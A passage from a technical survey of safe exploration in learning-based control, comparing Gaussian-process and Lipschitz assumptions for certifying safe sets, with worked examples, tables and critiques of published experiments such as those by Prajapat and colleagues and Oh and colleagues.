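This margin grows with the square of the number of steps, even if the dynamics push states apart. Normally distributed noise makes this possible. If $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\sigma_w$, the sampled function and the true one give almost the same distribution for the next state, so each step adds only a small difference in the expected cost. The accuracy required can still be demanding. For 100 steps, one state variable, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the sampled function to be within 0.00001 of the true one, and a machine with less noise needs an even closer match.

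In five simulated runs each on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode. A version that checked only the GP's mean prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. The method also worked on a real remote-controlled race car, but that experiment used neural networks instead of a GP, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem applies to the real machine, but it limits the average cost per episode, not the probability of entering an unsafe state. If a crash has a cost of 50 and the limit is 1, crashing in one episode out of a hundred adds only 0.5 to the average, so the policy can still meet the limit.

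## How much room does each approach leave?

A controller that keeps a machine at its starting point never breaks a safety limit, but the machine does no work. Wide safety margins bring a method closer to this extreme. In the LoSBO experiments, for example, a valid norm-based band prevented 30% of runs from starting. An engineer comparing two methods with the same safety probability therefore also has to consider how much of the safe region each lets her use.

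### The safely reachable set

It would be unfair to compare a certified set with everything that is safe, because no method that steps outwards from its measurements can cross an unsafe region. Researchers therefore use a smaller yardstick, the safely reachable set that appears in SafeOpt's theorem. Suppose the engineer knew the function on a set $S$ to within $\epsilon$ and had a valid Lipschitz constant $L$. She could then extend $S$ to

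$$R_\epsilon(S)=S\cup\{x : f(x')-\epsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\}.$$

She repeats this from the larger set until it stops growing. The limit, $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, is the safely reachable set for the seed $S_0$. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adapts the definition to a machine that moves between a finite number of states. The machine must also be able to reach each new state safely and return from it. In this paper, exploration is complete if the final certified set contains $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ and lies inside $\bar R_0(S_0)$, the safely reachable set under perfect knowledge.

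For the function $1-x$ from the LoSBO example, with $\epsilon=0.1$, the steps again approach 0.9, whatever valid $L$ the engineer uses. On a grid with spacing 0.1, however, the set stops at 0.8 with $L=2$. With $L=10$, the first step would be 0.09, which is less than the spacing, so the engineer never leaves the seed.

The reachable set also depends on what the engineer knows. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe theirs as the largest set that any safe algorithm with the same knowledge could reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the GP posterior, which gives a different set. So a method can explore its whole reachable set and still leave most of the safe region unused. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt's set may not contain the best setting. Its own algorithm avoids this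 problem by requiring a richer seed. For linear constraints, that seed needs a number of settings proportional to the dimension.

### Exploring until the two sets nearly meet

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, prove that a moving robot can explore nearly everything within its safe reach in a limited time. They assume that the engineer knows exactly how the robot moves but not where it is safe, as when a car doesn't know where the obstacles are. The safety function $q$ has a bounded RKHS norm, and a GP gives it a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ after $n$ measurements. These define two sets:

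$$S_n^{p}=\{x: l_n(x)\ge 0\},\qquad S_n^{o}=\{x: u_n(x)\ge 0\}.$$

The pessimistic set $S_n^p$ contains the states that are safe even in the worst case. The optimistic set $S_n^o$ contains every state that the measurements have not yet shown to be unsafe. If the band is valid, the true safe set lies between the two.

The robot may measure at any state in the pessimistic set where the band is at least $\epsilon$ wide, and it stops when there are none left. The squared widths at the measured states add up to at most $C\beta_n^2\gamma_n$, where $C=8/\ln(1+R^{-2})$ for noise level $R$. Each of them is at least $\epsilon^2$, so

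$$n\le \frac{C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n}{\epsilon^2}.$$

When the robot stops, the band is narrower than $\epsilon$ throughout the pessimistic set. At the border of that set the lower bound is zero, so the upper bound and the true value are both below $\epsilon$. Any path out of the set must cross this border. The set therefore already contains every state the robot could have reached while keeping $q\ge\epsilon$.

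For a robot with momentum, the engineer applies the same argument to states that the robot can reach from a known safe set and return from within a time $T$. This fails for some machines, such as Prajapat and colleagues' example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction. The pendulum has to swing close to an obstacle to learn about it, and by then it can't turn back. Their theorem excludes such systems but covers cars and drones that can make small corrections in any direction.

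The limit on $n$ is about 22,000 measurements for a norm limit of 2, noise of 0.1, a failure probability of 1%, an information gain of 10 and $\epsilon=0.1$. A limit exists only if the information gain $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, because $\beta_n^2$ grows about as fast as $\gamma_n$. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2 with six inputs, the growth limit given earlier was $n^{0.89}$, which is too fast, so the theorem does not guarantee that exploration ends.

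The simulations needed far fewer measurements. In 40 runs across ten random environments, a wheeled robot explored everywhere it could safely reach and never entered an unsafe state. A simulated car that only had to reach a goal found its way around a large obstacle after 146 measurements. It steered towards the best place in the optimistic set, and could stop as soon as the pessimistic set contained a place at least as good. But the experimenters set the squared scaling factor to 3, so the band extended only 1.73 standard deviations on each side. They also drew the safety functions from a GP, so the prior was correct by construction.

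### What a stronger assumption buys

In *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2017) compute a safe set for the same system under a Lipschitz assumption and under a GP prior. They know a linear model of the system and the effect of its controls, and have exact measurements of the remaining part, $d(x)$. The safe set is an ellipsoid on whose surface a linear controller must be able to keep a Lyapunov function from increasing, whatever value $d$ might take there.

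The Lipschitz version bounds the effect of $d$ at a state by its effect at the nearest measurement plus a constant times the distance. It needs a measurement within a distance $\delta$ of every state on the surface of the ellipsoidal safe set, so the set cannot extend more than $\delta$ beyond the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region containing all the measurements). The GP version uses the posterior mean plus or minus three standard deviations. It does not need dense data, so the safe set can extend beyond the measurements. In the two-dimensional example, with measurements on a grid and $\delta=0.15$, the GP version gave the larger safe set.

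The GP set can be smaller than the slope-limit set, although they say that its construction rules this out. In the running example, with one exact reading of 1, using three standard deviations certifies inputs out to 0.32, while a slope limit of 2 certifies them out to 0.5. A slope limit of 5 reduces that radius to 0.2. Which assumption leaves more room therefore depends on the values the engineer can justify.

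Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, measured the difference. They compute safe sets with an equation like the one that Fisac and colleagues solved for their quadrotor. The system enters this equation only through the Hamiltonian, which here is the fastest rate at which any control can move the state in a given direction,

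$$H(x,p)=\max_u\ p^\top f(x,u).$$

If the engineer replaces $H$ with a lower bound, the resulting safe set lies inside the true one. An earlier method computes this bound from recorded velocities and a Lipschitz constant. The new method puts an ellipsoid of $\beta$ standard deviations around the GP's predicted velocity for each state and control, uses the worst velocity in each ellipsoid, and picks the best control. For a probability of 90%, it draws 1,000 functions from the posterior, records each function's largest deviation from the mean, and sets $\beta$ to the 901st smallest of these deviations.

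Their main test was a system with two state variables and two controls, whose dynamics were a random polynomial. The system had to reach a small disc without leaving a square. All methods used the same 50 exact observations.

| Method | Share of the true safe set recovered | $\beta$ | Largest true error found, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of 6.63 | 11.4% | – | – |
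| GP, squared exponential | 92.4% | 4.11 | 3.28 |
| GP, squared exponential + linear | 91.9% | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| GP, Matérn 5/2 | 57.0% | 4.44 | 4.30 |

The Lipschitz method recovered only an eighth as much as the GP with the squared exponential kernel, even though its constant was computed from the true dynamics. One reason is that this single constant has to cover the most sensitive control everywhere. Another is that the method can use only the controls in the data, whereas the GP predicts the effect of every control. The gap therefore doesn't come from the smoothness assumption alone. The system also suited a smooth kernel, because the velocity was a linear function of the state for any fixed control. With the rougher Matérn kernel, the GP's advantage over the Lipschitz method shrank by more than a third.

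This test provides little evidence about extrapolation, because the observations, though sparse, were spread at random over the whole square and the full range of controls.

In a second test, the true dynamics were a draw from the GP prior, so the Bayesian assumption held exactly. With 100 observations, the Lipschitz method recovered 51.3% of the safe set. The GP recovered between 68.3% and 78.8%, depending on the permitted failure probability, but its guarantee holds only at the numerical solver's grid points. Oh and colleagues also give a larger $\beta$ whose guarantee covers the whole continuous domain. With this $\beta$ and a permitted failure probability of 0.1%, the GP recovered 48.7%, slightly less than the Lipschitz method. The comparison used only one system, which Oh and colleagues chose from three draws because its safe sets made the clearest picture.

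### More room from the same assumption

A better proof can also enlarge the certified set without assuming a stricter limit on the function. Far from the data, the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis gave ±5.7 in the running example, although the norm limit alone implies ±2. That bound multiplies its allowance for noise by $\sigma(x)$, which is largest far from the readings, even though noise can hardly affect predictions there because they give the readings almost no weight.

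*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* corrects this. Let $\mathbf w(x)=(K+\tau^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x)$ be the weights that the GP gives to the readings. For noise that is $R$-sub-Gaussian, the new bound after $t$ readings is

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le B\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)-\tau^2\|\mathbf w(x)\|^2}+R\,\|\mathbf w(x)\|\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4c_tM}{\delta}}+\Delta .$$

The first term covers the uncertainty about the function that remains after the readings, and the second covers noise. As in the proof by Lederer and colleagues, $M$ is the number of points in an imaginary grid, and $\Delta$ covers the inputs between those points. The number $c_t=\pi^2t^2/6$ spreads the failure probability over all rounds. Far from the data, the weights go to zero and only $B\sqrt{k(x,x)}+\Delta$ remains.

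For the running example, with a domain 10 units long and a grid fine enough for $\Delta=0.001$, the two bounds compare as follows.

| | Abbasi-Yadkori | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius after one reading at zero | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Certified radius after 100 readings at zero | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Half-width of the band far away, after 100 readings | 6.3 | 2.0 |

Repeated readings now help, because averaging them reduces the noise term. But the new proof assumes the measured inputs were fixed in advance, so unlike Abbasi-Yadkori's proof, it does not cover adaptive procedures such as SafeOpt.

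The paper tested its bounds on the controller benchmark from the first section, with up to 1,000 readings. The success rate was the share of 1,000 test states in which the controller found an action that passed its safety test. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest rate throughout. With few readings, a 2021 bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had the highest rate, by less than 1.1%. The new bound soon did better as readings were added, because the noise factor in the 2021 bound grows like the square root of their number. After 1,000 readings, the new bound also gave the lowest control costs, close to those of a controller with perfect knowledge of the system.

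A harder version used chi-squared noise, which produces large errors too often to be sub-Gaussian. The new bound, adapted for such noise, reached a success rate of 71.6%. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's 2019 bound for heavy-tailed noise, the controller never found an acceptable action. That bound also covers noise with much heavier tails, so some of the difference comes from its weaker assumptions.

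### Checks that only an experimenter can run

In all these comparisons the experimenters knew the true function, so they could compute the true safe set and test their own assumptions. Oh and colleagues tested theirs on 10,000 random pairs of state and control, dividing the GP's actual error by its predicted standard deviation. The largest ratio stayed below $\beta$ for every kernel, and they concluded that every certified set lay inside the true one. However, they checked only one in 10,000 of the 100 million pairs on the solver's grid, and they chose $\beta$ from that sample, although their theorem requires the whole grid. The Matérn kernel, which certified the least, came closest to failing, with a largest ratio of 4.30 against a limit of 4.44. An engineer with a real machine can compute these ratios only where she has taken measurements.

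Other published examples would fail such a check. The benchmark's unknown function is $e^{-x^2}\sin 10x$, and the controller assumed that its norm was at most 1. Under the stated kernel, which has a lengthscale of 0.05, the norm is about 2.4. The function's highest peak (0.98) and lowest trough (−0.98) are six lengthscales apart and alone require a norm of 1.4. All the bounds in the main comparison used the same invalid limit on the norm, so their ranking probably stands, but a valid one would have lowered the success rates.

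Wabersich and Zeilinger's second example has a similar problem. A learning algorithm started with data within 0.2 of the origin on each axis, and the safe set grew as the algorithm collected more. Because the prior standard deviation was 0.05, the band far from the data extends only 0.15 to either side of a constant. One component of the true function, $0.5x^2\sin 6x$, reaches 0.88 at $x=1.35$, a point well within the permitted range of 4. The band would be wrong there until the system had collected data nearby.

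When the true function is unknown, a mistakenly large certified set can look like a success. For $\cos 5x$, the invalid band of two standard deviations certified a set more than twice as large as the correct slope limit did.
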